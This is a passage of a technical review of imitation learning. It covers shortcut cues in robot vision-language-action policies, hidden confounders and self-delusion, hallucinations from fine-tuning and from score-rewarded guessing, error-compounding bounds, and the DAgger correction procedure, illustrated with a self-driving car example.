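The researchers tested whether overlap helped on a real robot arm. They trained π0, a large vision-language-action model, on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then tested it on each object from the other object's viewpoint. The robot succeeded 20% of the time and often went for the wrong object. When they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, success rose to 75% and the wrong-object behaviour disappeared, although the new demonstrations included neither of the tested combinations. Generating images from the missing viewpoints with software raised success from 20% to 55%.

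In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint. Success on unfamiliar combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero because each viewpoint now identified a single task.

The same reasoning applies to the car company. If it recorded only motorway driving in one city and only parking in another, footage of roundabouts from a third city would add variety, but the city would still indicate the task just as well. Footage of parking in the first city would help more. For the car that never sets off, the useful recordings show a stationary driver starting to move, and another hour of waiting at red lights adds few of them.

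This account fits the practice of some leading developers. According to Xing and colleagues, the makers of π0.5 and Gemini Robotics largely avoid Open X-Embodiment and use datasets that hold some factors fixed while systematically varying others. Those systems also differ from their rivals in many other ways, so their success is only weak evidence for this account. Xing and colleagues also haven't identified which cues policies pick up from the full dataset.

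### Training a robot to ignore the cue

The choice of model, as well as the training data, affects how often a robot relies on the scene instead of the task it was given. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped. π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the right task only 10% of the time. Replacing SmolVLA's vision-language component with one that scores higher on general benchmarks made it more prone to the shortcut.

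To find out why, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the images to the actions one layer at a time. In the early layers, the images pushed every model they examined towards the wrong task. SmolVLA's later layers used the instruction to correct this, but the later layers of the shortcut-prone models corrected it weakly or not at all.

Their remedy, task scrubbing, resembles the adversary used against copycat policies. A classifier is trained to identify the task from the image features, and training alters the features so that it fails. Scrubbing raised π0's success on swapped viewpoints from 0% to 48% and stopped it from attempting the wrong task, with almost no loss on the familiar combinations. On π0.5, the method worked in only two of three training runs, and success on familiar combinations fell from 66% to 45%.

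A new classifier trained after scrubbing can still identify the task from the images, so scrubbing doesn't delete the cue. Gerigk and colleagues think the constantly changing features make the images unreliable during training, so the policy learns to use the instruction. Penalising attention to the images worked less well, and π0 still attempted the wrong task in 68% of trials.

On a real robot, one SmolVLA variant had learned to use a cup's colour and the background to decide where to put the cup. Scrubbing raised its success on swapped combinations from 0% to 100% of 40 trials, though the researchers trained only one model for each condition. They tested only pairs of tasks, and they set the strength of the scrubbing partly by how well each model did on swapped combinations. A company would therefore need to know the cue already and have tests in which it no longer predicts the right action.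 Collecting a few bridging demonstrations might then work just as well.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) try to cover many visual cues at once with a method called DILL, described in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*. They change the viewpoint, background, camera or image quality in copies of robot videos. One network learns to ignore these changes by giving the same output for every copy of a clip, while a second network learns to recognise them. The policy then predicts the first network's output for the next few moments and uses that prediction to choose its actions. Training also discourages the policy's description of the current scene from including the visual details that the second network picks up.

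On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes the appearance of familiar tasks, DILL averaged 69.1%, which is 11.4 percentage points above the strongest baseline, OpenVLA-OFT. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Average of the four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.3 | 10.4 | 76.8 | 93.6 | 49.9 | 57.7 |
| DILL's base model, trained on altered videos | 82.0 | 39.3 | 56.8 | 50.5 | 6.3 | 38.2 |
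| DILL | 81.6 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 68.7 | 69.1 |

DILL's lead comes from the tests with camera changes and sensor noise. OpenVLA-OFT did better with new lighting or backgrounds, and much better when nothing changed. DILL had also trained on videos altered in ways broadly similar to the test, though not on the test images themselves. Training on the same videos without DILL's method gave only 38.2% (middle row), which suggests that the videos alone don't explain DILL's score. None of the models had a wrist camera, though many real robots do.

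Another test swapped viewpoints between tasks. The base model never succeeded, and predicting ordinary image features of the future didn't help. With DILL, success rose to 58%. On a real robot, DILL followed the instruction in 80.2% of swapped trials, compared with 29.7% for the base model. A version that predicted the present rather than the future reached 83.3%, so the improvement seems to come from ignoring appearance rather than from predicting the future. Predicting the future helped more with disturbances absent from training, such as cast shadows and moving backgrounds, where it raised success from 77.2% to 82.0%.

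Both of these remedies change how a model trains. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) instead adjusts the actions of an already trained policy as it runs, to make it rely less on backgrounds and textures and more on the relevant objects.

Kim and colleagues warn that ignoring appearance too thoroughly can remove information the robot needs, because a background that is irrelevant in one situation can be part of the task in another. A wet road doesn't affect which exit the company's car should take, but it greatly affects how early the car should brake.

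## When the demonstrator knew something the learner cannot see

A driver hears on the radio that there is ice on a bridge and slows down. The company's car records the view and the pedals but not the radio, so the recordings leave out the reason the driver slowed down. In the brake-light example, a policy could have learned the real reason for braking because the pedestrian was in the picture.

Suppose the fleet records 1,000 winter crossings of the bridge. On 100 of them, the radio warned of ice and the driver slowed from 80 km/h to 40. The road looks equally dark and wet every time. Even with a million more crossings like these, a cloned policy that samples its actions would slow on one crossing in ten, at random, so it would take 90 of every 100 icy crossings at full speed. A policy that always takes the most common action would never slow, and one that outputs the average speed would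 cross at 76 km/h with or without ice.

The policy may also learn to slow in response to something visible. If 80 of the 100 warnings came on the 200 crossings with a low sun in view, the policy will slow 40% of the time when the sun is low and 2.5% of the time otherwise. Using the camera this way is reasonable in winter, but the car will still slow for a low sun on a June evening, when it no longer predicts a warning.

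If a driver has been warned of ice and the learner cannot see the warning, the warning is a hidden confounder, because it affects the driver's action and the ice affects how well that action turns out. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of car horns and screeching tyres, which human drivers hear but a car with only cameras or lidar does not. Programs used as demonstrators in simulators cause the same problem. *LEAD* (2025) describes some that react to parts of the scene outside the learner's sensor range, and cites earlier work showing that such demonstrations can be unsafe to imitate.

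### A policy that takes its own guess as evidence

The problem gets worse if the policy also receives its own past actions. In the recordings, a driver who has begun to slow has always heard a warning. If the car slows by chance, a model of those recordings assigns a 100% probability to a warning, although the true probability is still 10%.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. They illustrate it with a slot machine that has five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The learner has an accurate model of all this but doesn't know which lever, θ, is best in the current game. After an action *a* and a result *o*, Bayes' rule gives

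$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The middle term measures what the choice of lever reveals about θ. That is useful when the demonstrator made the choice. When the model made it, without knowing θ, the choice reveals nothing, and the correct calculation leaves the term out:

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\;\propto\;P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

This is the same *do* as in the brake-light example, where an engineer set the light by hand. Suppose the model pulls lever 3 at random and wins nothing:

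| | Own pull counted as evidence | Own pull treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Lever 3 is best | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 |
| Each other lever is best | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015 | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Probability that lever 3 is best | 0.03/0.09 = 33% | 0.05/0.65 = 8% |

In the left-hand column, pulling lever 3 and losing raises the probability that it is the best lever above the initial 20%. The demonstrator is six times as likely to pull a lever when it is the best one, while a loss is only three times as likely on a bad lever as on the best one. The model treats its own choice as if the demonstrator had made it, so the choice outweighs the loss.

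Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for 20 rounds. The version that counted its own pulls as evidence found the best lever in one run and mostly repeated a wrong one in the other two. The version that treated them as interventions tried more levers and came to favour the best one in all three runs.

This error remains no matter how much data the model has, unlike the copycat problem described earlier. It disappears if nothing relevant is hidden, and it matters little if the observations soon reveal the hidden fact.

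To train a policy that treats its own actions correctly, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then have the demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, show what they would have done at that point. Recordings alone can't generally replace this. If the policy pulls lever 3 where the recorded demonstrator pulled lever 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with lever 3 may come from a game where a different lever is best.

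### When acting reveals the hidden fact

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, worked out when a policy that trains on the results of its own actions can catch up with a better-informed demonstrator. The policy must eventually be able to infer the hidden fact from what it observes, and its early mistakes must be repairable. If both conditions hold and the policy is flexible enough, its average performance approaches the demonstrator's over a long task. A policy trained only on recordings of the demonstrator has no such guarantee, because its early errors can affect everything that follows.

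This was tested on a similar five-lever problem with unreliable feedback. The interactive method matched the demonstrator wherever the feedback carried any information. The method that used only recordings worked under some settings and failed under others that were almost the same. In one failure, it chose a lever at random and kept pulling it, so after 2,000 rounds it was right only one time in five. It worked under a wider range of settings when the demonstrator made more mistakes, because each pull was then weaker evidence about the best lever.

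In another test, a simulated robot had to run at a target speed that only the demonstrator knew. The learner could observe whether it was running above or below the target, so a short history should have helped. But behaviour cloning performed worse when given the last five steps. DAgger, the interactive method, did not decline sharply.

The robot can run too fast for a moment and correct itself, but the car may detect the ice on the bridge only by skidding, and a crash can't be repaired. Interaction would help more with a hidden fact such as the weight of the car's load, which the car can estimate from a few gentle stops.

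### What recordings alone can support

A learner can sometimes imitate a demonstrator successfully without seeing everything the demonstrator responded to. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact test for when this is possible, based on a causal graph of the task. It begins with an example where imitation fails. Drones film motorway traffic from above, recording the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail lights that drivers respond to. In a simplified version, the right action depends on both the traffic and the tail light ahead, which is equally likely to be on or off whatever the traffic looks like. The drivers always act correctly and score 1, while a policy that reproduces exactly how often they accelerated in each kind of traffic scores 0.5.

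Cloning is safe if the policy receives everything that directly influenced the demonstrator's choice. If it doesn't, the test is to delete the arrows leading out of the action in the graph and check whether some set of the policy's inputs blocks every remaining connection between the action and the outcome. If such a set exists, imitation works. If not, the graph alone can't guarantee success, although a particular dataset may still make it possible. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to tasks with several decisions in a row.

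For example, a driver might choose between two equally good routes according to which song is playing. The learner can't observe the song, but the song doesn't affect the journey, so a policy that picks each route as often as the driver did will do equally well. The ice warning fails the test because ice affects both the driver's choice and the result. Engineers have to supply the graph, and a mistake in it could make an unsafe imitation look safe. Passing the test guarantees only that the policy matches the demonstrator's results, which may be poor.

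The demonstrator may also be unaware of something that affected the recordings. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) give the example of airline ticket pricing, where experts know about seasons and events that the data leaves out. Operating costs also affect the final price, but the experts don't know them when they set the profit margin. A learner should try to infer the season, because the experts took it into account, but should not copy the effect of the costs.

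Their method separates the two by using older history. Suppose gusts of wind push the company's car around while the driver steers, and a gust's effects on the recorded steering last less than *k* steps. What happened *k* steps ago then carries no information about the current gust, though it still helps predict the current situation. The method looks for a policy π that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi(h_t)\;\big|\;h_{t-k}\big]=0$$

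Here *a_t* is the recorded action, *h_t* is the history up to now, and *h_{t−k}* is the older part of that history. The policy must leave no average error that the older history could predict. This works only if the disturbance fades within a known time and is simply added to the intended action. The longer the disturbance lasts, the less the older history helps. Even a perfect result gives only the demonstrator's average action given what the learner can observe, which is still 76 km/h at the bridge.

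If the company can't record the radio, it can change how the demonstrators drive. *LEAD* restricts the program that demonstrates driving so that it relies less on information the learner lacks. In the bridge example, the driver would keep the radio off and slow down on every cold, wet crossing because any of them might be icy.

### Answers without the knowledge behind them

Language models can have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that makes up a menu item and later treats its own sentence as evidence of what is on the menu. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language models acting as agents repeat a call even when the transcript shows that it just failed, and examines how much the call's presence in the transcript contributes to the repetition. Hidden information need not be the cause of this repetition, since language models also tend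 to repeat text in general.

Fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples, creates a knowledge gap between demonstrator and model more directly. Someone who answers "Where is Benedict located?" with "Hubbard County" knows the answer or has looked it up. A model that has never learned this fact lacks that basis for the answer, but it can still copy the habit of naming a place with confidence. Several researchers therefore suspected that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches models to hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods.

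Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the question in their title, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, on Google's PaLM 2. They asked the pretrained model each question many times and classified a fact as unknown if it never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it only on unknown facts. The model answered 37.5% of test questions correctly when they stopped training at the best point, but only 25.8% when they continued until it had memorised every example. Its accuracy on facts it had known well fell from 95.6% to 55.8% with the extra training. The model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones, so stopping early avoided most of the harm.

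They also took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Like demonstrations from the driver with the radio off, the new examples show what to do with only the information the learner has. But the share of all test questions answered correctly fell to about 36%, so the model also declined some questions it would have got right.

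Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model that lacks the answer falls back on a blind guess, the single response pattern that gives the lowest average loss over all the unfamiliar training examples. At the bridge, the blind guess is to slow 10% of the time. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions, with the correct answers to the unfamiliar ones split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers approached half B and half C.

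"I don't know" worked the same way. Models trained to give this answer to unfamiliar questions gave it more often as test questions got harder for them. When the researchers assigned the same number of "I don't know" labels at random, the model gave the answer about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) challenge part of this account in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They again found that learning new facts reduced accuracy on old ones, by about 15 percentage points. They then taught models invented places, giving some of them realistic names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes. If the damage came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it. With a million new facts, realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, while codes reduced it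 by between 0 and 4. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose steadily as the invented names became more similar to real ones in the model's internal activity.

Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with similar facts already stored. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier version's outputs cut the loss from about 15 points to 2, while still letting it learn the new facts. This is strong evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't conflict with Kang's finding about questions the model could never answer, because Kaplan and colleagues count only errors on questions it used to answer correctly.

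### Grading that rewards guessing

Another explanation for models' false statements is that developers' tests reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues compare models to students facing a hard exam in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and develop the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Pretraining produces some false statements, even from text without errors, because isolated facts follow no pattern. In their simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could correct this, but most popular tests give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

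Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* and abstaining scores 0. A model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering if

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With no penalty, any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kang and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, so a random guess among four options averaged −1.75. The models guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and increasingly abstained when it scored 0. Grading can therefore teach a model to guess, as imitation can. But grading can't be the whole explanation, because the models in the fine-tuning experiments got worse without any reward for guessing.

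The 2026 paper also tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on short factual questions. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who chose models by accuracy would reject the method. On the same test, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although more than three-quarters of o4-mini's answers were wrong and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. When the questions included the scoring rules, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini, which suggests that it had scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less.

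## How small errors grow over a task

A policy trained by careful demonstrators, with no misleading cues and all the information it needs, will still make small mistakes. How much harm these do depends largely on whether the policy can return to familiar situations afterwards.

Suppose the company's car chooses an action ten times a second, so a task of 1,000 steps lasts 100 seconds. In situations like those in the recordings, it has a 0.1% chance of choosing wrongly at each step. If the car can undo each mistake immediately, it loses 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 step on average.

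Now suppose there is no way back. After one mistake the car is somewhere no driver went, and every later step goes wrong too. It is still on course at step *t* only if it chose correctly *t* times in a row, which has a probability of 0.999 multiplied by itself *t* times. That is 90% at step 100, 61% at step 500 and 37% at step 1,000. Adding up the chance of being off course at each step gives the average number of lost steps. With ε for the chance of a mistake and *H* for the number of steps (the horizon), the sum is

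$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\big]\;=\;H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big]}{\varepsilon}$$

For 1,000 steps this comes to about 368, against 1 when the car can undo its mistakes.

| Steps in the task | Steps lost if mistakes can be undone at once | Steps lost with no way back | Share of the task lost with no way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 9% |
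| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9,001 | 90% |

In the shorter tasks, the loss is close to ε*H*²/2, so doubling the length nearly quadruples it. In very long tasks the car almost always goes wrong early, and the loss can't exceed the length of the task.

### The quadratic bound

The standard result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Let *J* be the total cost of a task in which each step costs between 0 and 1, π* the demonstrator's policy and π̂ the learned one. Here ε is the learned policy's average error rate in the situations the demonstrator met, which is what an open-loop test estimates. Then

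$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+H^2\varepsilon$$

Over *H* steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most *H*ε. A mistake can spoil at most *H* steps, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most *H*²ε.

That is twice the figure from the sum above, because ε is only an average and the mistakes may all come at the start. The lecture slides *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) give a three-state example of this. In road terms, the car starts at a fork, where the driver turns left onto the correct road and then goes straight for the rest of the task. Going straight at the fork leads to a wrong road. The driver would turn left there to get back, but no driver ever went there.

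Suppose each drive lasts 1,000 steps and begins at a fork where the human driver turns, then goes straight. A policy that fails to turn in 10% of drives, but otherwise goes straight as the driver does, has an average error rate on the recordings of 10%/1,000 = 0.01%. But when it drives itself, it takes the wrong road in one drive out of ten, never turns back and gets all 1,000 steps wrong. The average loss is 100 steps per drive, exactly *H*²ε. A policy that never turns at the fork would still match the driver on 99.9% of recorded steps, but would get every step of its own drives wrong.

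The quadratic bound is therefore tight, meaning that nobody can prove a smaller one from ε and *H* alone. But behaviour cloning wouldn't necessarily produce a policy that reaches the bound. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) that cloning makes no mistakes on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration. One recording is also enough to show that the driver turns left at the fork.

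Errors can accumulate even if they aren't permanent. Sokolov also describes a program that labels a sequence of items, using its previous label as an input. In the simplest case, the right label is the same throughout, and the program repeats its previous label but has a small chance ε of switching. One switch makes every following label wrong until another switch corrects it. With ε at 0.1% and 1,000 items, his formula gives about 284 wrong labels. If the program received the correct previous label each time, as it does in training, it would get about one wrong.

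### What recovery is worth

A driver who finds the car half a metre too close to the kerb can usually steer back within a second or two. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turn this into a number, *u*. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that

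$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

The proof compares drives in which the policy hands control to the demonstrator one step later each time. For example, the policy might control the first 50 steps of one drive and the first 51 of the next, with the demonstrator controlling the rest. The two drives differ only in who chooses the action at step 51. If the policy and the demonstrator would choose the same action, the cost stays the same; otherwise, it rises by at most *u*. Going from a drive controlled entirely by the demonstrator to one controlled entirely by the policy takes *H* such comparisons, so the total increase is at most *u* × *H* × the chance of disagreeing.

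If a policy loses at most 10 steps to each mistake, an error rate of 0.1% means it loses no more than 10 steps in 1,000. If a mistake can ruin the whole task, *u* is as large as *H*, and the bound is quadratic again.

But ε_own measures disagreement with the driver in the situations the policy itself reaches, so it differs from the error rate in the first bound, which is measured on the recordings. The policy that always goes straight at the fork has an error rate of 0.1% on the recordings and 100% on its own drives, because the driver would have turned left at every point along the wrong road. A single left turn would correct the mistake, but the policy never learned to make one.

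To lower ε_own, someone has to show the policy what to do in those situations. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, in which the demonstrator labels the situations the policy reaches with the action they would take, and the policy is then retrained. Under some technical conditions, and after a number of rounds that grows roughly with *uH*, one of the resulting policies comes within *uH*ε_N plus a constant of the demonstrator. Here ε_N is the lowest error rate any available policy could have achieved across all the situations collected. More rounds won't help if the network is too simple to fit the demonstrator's answers.

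### Does the learner need to ask?

For a decade, the two bounds seemed to argue clearly for interaction, since the bound for behaviour cloning grows with the square of the horizon *H* and the bound for interactive methods grows in proportion to it. Rajaraman and colleagues then asked what any method could guarantee with a fixed number of demonstrations. Their setting has a finite number *S* of situations, and the right action in each can change from one step to the next. With *N* demonstrations from a consistent demonstrator, behaviour cloning loses at most about *SH*²/*N* on average, ignoring constant factors.

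They also proved that no method can guarantee better than this, even if it can question the demonstrator during *N* attempts of its own. Some situations will not come up in those attempts. When the learner later meets one, it doesn't know what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads, and in the worst case a wrong guess puts it in a state it cannot escape.

An exact simulator helps even if the learner asks no further questions. If the learner knows where every action leads, the loss grows at most with *H* to the power of 1.5. Over 1,000 steps, the simulator lowers this limit by a factor of about 32, again leaving out constants.

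The trap is an extreme assumption, because not even the demonstrator can get out of it. In a 2021 follow-up, *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues observe that drivers can often recover from a local mistake, and they add a limit, the same quantity as *u*, on the loss one wrong action can cause. A learner that can question the demonstrator then loses about *uSH*/*N*, while a learner with only recordings can still lose about *SH*²/*N* in the worst case. With 1,000 steps and *u* = 10, the recordings-only learner may need 100 times as many demonstrations to do as well. Interaction therefore has a provable advantage here, but only when mistakes can be repaired.

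All of this concerns a learner that has to work out a separate rule for each step of the task. A self-driving car normally uses the same network at step 900 as at step 9. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise a result by Foster and colleagues (2024) that applies when the learner chooses from a fixed set of candidate policies and the demonstrator's own policy is in the set. If the demonstrator is consistent and training uses the log loss (the behaviour cloning objective given at the start), the loss is at most about

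$$\frac{H\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where |Π| is the number of candidates and *n* the number of demonstrations.

A small example shows why the second factor of *H* disappears. Suppose the company has 1,000 candidate policies, one of which always does what the drivers do. Call a candidate bad if it would disagree with the driver somewhere in more than 1% of drives. The chance that a bad candidate agrees with the driver throughout 1,000 recorded drives is below 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%. Even if the other 999 candidates are all bad, the chance that any of them agrees throughout is at most about 4%. The log loss rules out every candidate that disagrees with the driver anywhere in the recordings, just as it ruled out the policy that always stopped at the stop sign.

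That calculation doesn't depend on the length of a drive. A candidate that passes will probably go wrong in at most 1% of its own drives too, because it follows the driver's course until the first disagreement. Even if a mistake ruins the whole drive, the average loss is at most 1% of the steps, whether a drive has 100 steps or 10,000. A longer drive gives the candidate more chances to go wrong, but also provides more evidence about the same rule.

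This is compatible with the quadratic results. If the car needed a separate rule for each step, the number of possible policies would grow with the horizon *H*. With *S* situations and *A* actions, that number would be *A* to the power of *SH*. Its logarithm is *SH* log *A*, and multiplying by *H*/*n* gives *H*² growth again. The 2021 paper finds the same contrast for demonstrators who follow a linear rule. The guarantee for cloning grows with *H*² when the rule has separate parameters for each step, and a method that uses shared parameters reduces this to *H*.

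So the horizon alone can't justify interaction, at least for discrete choices and a shared network. The case for it depends more on how far the other conditions hold. No policy that chooses from camera images alone can represent the driver who slowed because of a radio warning, so the guarantee doesn't cover that driver. Human demonstrators are also inconsistent. For them, the bound becomes *H* times the square root of log|Π|/*n*, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues show that this slow rate is unavoidable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal.

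### When no action matches exactly

The bounds so far are based on how often the policy and the demonstrator choose different actions. That works for moves in chess or words in a sentence. But if a driver turns the wheel by 3.20 degrees and the policy turns it by 3.21, the actions count as different, and if this happens at every step, the error rate is 100%. The quadratic bound then can't rule out complete failure, even if the car drives well. The effect of a steering error depends on its size and on how the vehicle responds to it.

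Let *x* be the car's distance from the driver's course. At each step, the existing distance is multiplied by some number *m*, and the policy adds a new error of 1 mm:

$$x_{t+1}=m\,x_t+1$$

If *m* is 0.9, old errors fade, and the distance never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 mm, no matter how long the drive is. If *m* is 1.1, the distance grows exponentially, which soon overtakes any quadratic growth, and reaches 1.2 metres after 50 steps and 138 metres after 100.

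Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a learned policy's errors can grow even in a system where errors fade by themselves. Their systems are stable, both when left alone and under the demonstrator's control, and the demonstrator is smooth and consistent. Even if the learned policy is also smooth and consistent, in the worst case its error on the task exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task.

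The policy reacts to its own deviations, and a wrong reaction can make a stable system unstable. If the car, left alone, drifts back to its course with *m* = 0.9, and the policy steers it further off course by 20% of each deviation, *m* becomes 1.1. The proof constructs two systems, each with its own demonstrator, that the learner can't distinguish using the recordings. Each demonstrator's reactions keep its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but wouldn't imitate either demonstrator, and any policy that imitates them well risks destabilising one of the systems.

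The result holds for every method that learns only from the demonstrator's data, including methods that infer a reward from it, as long as the policy they produce is of this simple kind and the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions.

Simchowitz and colleagues tested several policies on a simulated system designed so that small errors would grow. Plain behaviour cloning with squared error strayed further and further from the demonstrator's course. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved again with action chunking, which means choosing several actions at a time and carrying them out without observing the system in between. Taking random actions, or none at all, caused larger errors at first, but those errors stopped growing, and both approaches eventually did better than every learned policy.

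This offers a new reason to use diffusion policies and action chunking, two popular techniques in robotics. Diffusion policies are usually justified by the fact that demonstrators do the same task in different ways, but here the demonstrator had only one way. Chunking probably helps because the policy can't react wrongly to new observations while it carries out a chunk, which gives old errors time to fade. The drawback for a car is that with chunks of eight actions at ten per second, it can't respond to a pedestrian for up to 0.8 seconds.

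If the system itself may be unstable, a learner that has only recordings cannot avoid the exponential growth in the worst case, whatever policy or algorithm it uses. A pole balanced on a cart is unstable in this sense, because a small lean becomes a bigger one. Widrow's trainable unit nevertheless learned to balance one. Another theorem by Simchowitz and colleagues suggests how this can happen. If the demonstrator keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations, even plain cloning limits how much errors compound. Pomerleau's shifted camera images provided some of that spread artificially.

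### Rounding the actions

Many vision-language-action models round each continuous action to one of a fixed set of values and predict that value, much as a language model predicts a word. This allows training with the log loss, but more demonstrations don't remove the rounding error, which can compound over a task like any other error.

Cao and Xie show that the damage from rounding grows no faster than a fixed power of the horizon if two conditions hold. First, the system must be stable, so that the effect of a difference between two actions fades over time. In the strongest version of this condition, the effect shrinks by a constant factor at every step, as with *m* = 0.9 above. Second, the rounded policy must be smooth in a probabilistic sense, so that a slightly different situation changes the probabilities of its actions only slightly. Under both conditions, the number of demonstrations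 needed also matches the best that earlier work showed to be possible.

The smoothness condition is stricter than the everyday meaning of "smooth". A policy that outputs a single steering angle for each view, and changes it gradually as the view changes, can fail the condition, and Cao and Xie confirm that errors can still grow exponentially under such policies. Rounding steering angles into equal bins limits the error for every possible action. Rounding them to a learned set of representative actions may break the smoothness condition even when the average error on the demonstrator's data is small, and the losses can then be large. Cao and Xie propose adding a learned model of the system, which removes the need for smoothness and slows the growth of error with the horizon.

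Engineers can choose the bins, but stability depends largely on the vehicle and the road. A car that recovers gently from a steering error on dry asphalt may spin after the same error on ice.

### Measured against the demonstrator

Every bound here limits how much worse the policy does than the demonstrator, which has some value for safety. Ross and Bagnell's result holds for any cost between 0 and 1 per step, so the company could set the cost to 1 for each traffic violation and 0 otherwise. A low enough error rate would then guarantee that the car commits at most a few more violations than its drivers.

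The drivers' own violations remain in the term *J*(π*). Suppose a drive of 1,000 steps passes ten stop signs and the drivers roll through all of them. A policy that copies the drivers perfectly has an error rate of zero and the best guarantee available, but it commits ten violations per drive. A policy that drives identically except that it stops at every sign commits no violations. If each stop counts as one step, this second policy disagrees with the drivers 1% of the time, and the quadratic bound allows it up to 10 + 1,000² × 0.01 = 10,010 violations, about ten times the number of steps.

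## Correcting a policy in the situations it reaches

Pomerleau's shifted camera images covered positions his driver had never reached. In interactive correction, a person instead shows the policy what to do in the situations it has reached by itself.

### The DAgger procedure

DAgger is short for Dataset Aggregation. Ross and colleagues start with a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations and improve it in rounds:

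1. Let the current policy do the task, and record the situations it reaches.
2. Have the demonstrator label each situation with the action they would take there.
3. Add the labelled situations to all the data collected so far.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 1, and at the end keep the policy that does best on a validation test.

If the company's car ends up half a metre too close to the kerb, the driver might label that view "steer three degrees left". The next policy learns to steer back, then makes its mistakes somewhere else, and the driver labels those in the next round. Each new policy trains on all the data collected so far, including the corrections to earlier policies.

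The first few policies are poor and can end up in places a better one would never visit. Ross and colleagues therefore let the demonstrator do some of the driving. At each step of round *i*, the demonstrator's action takes effect with probability β_i, and the policy's action takes effect otherwise:

$$\pi_i=\beta_i\,\pi^*+(1-\beta_i)\,\hat\pi_i$$

The value of β usually starts at 1 and falls towards 0. In practice, the simplest schedule often works best, in which the demonstrator controls the whole first round and none of the later ones.

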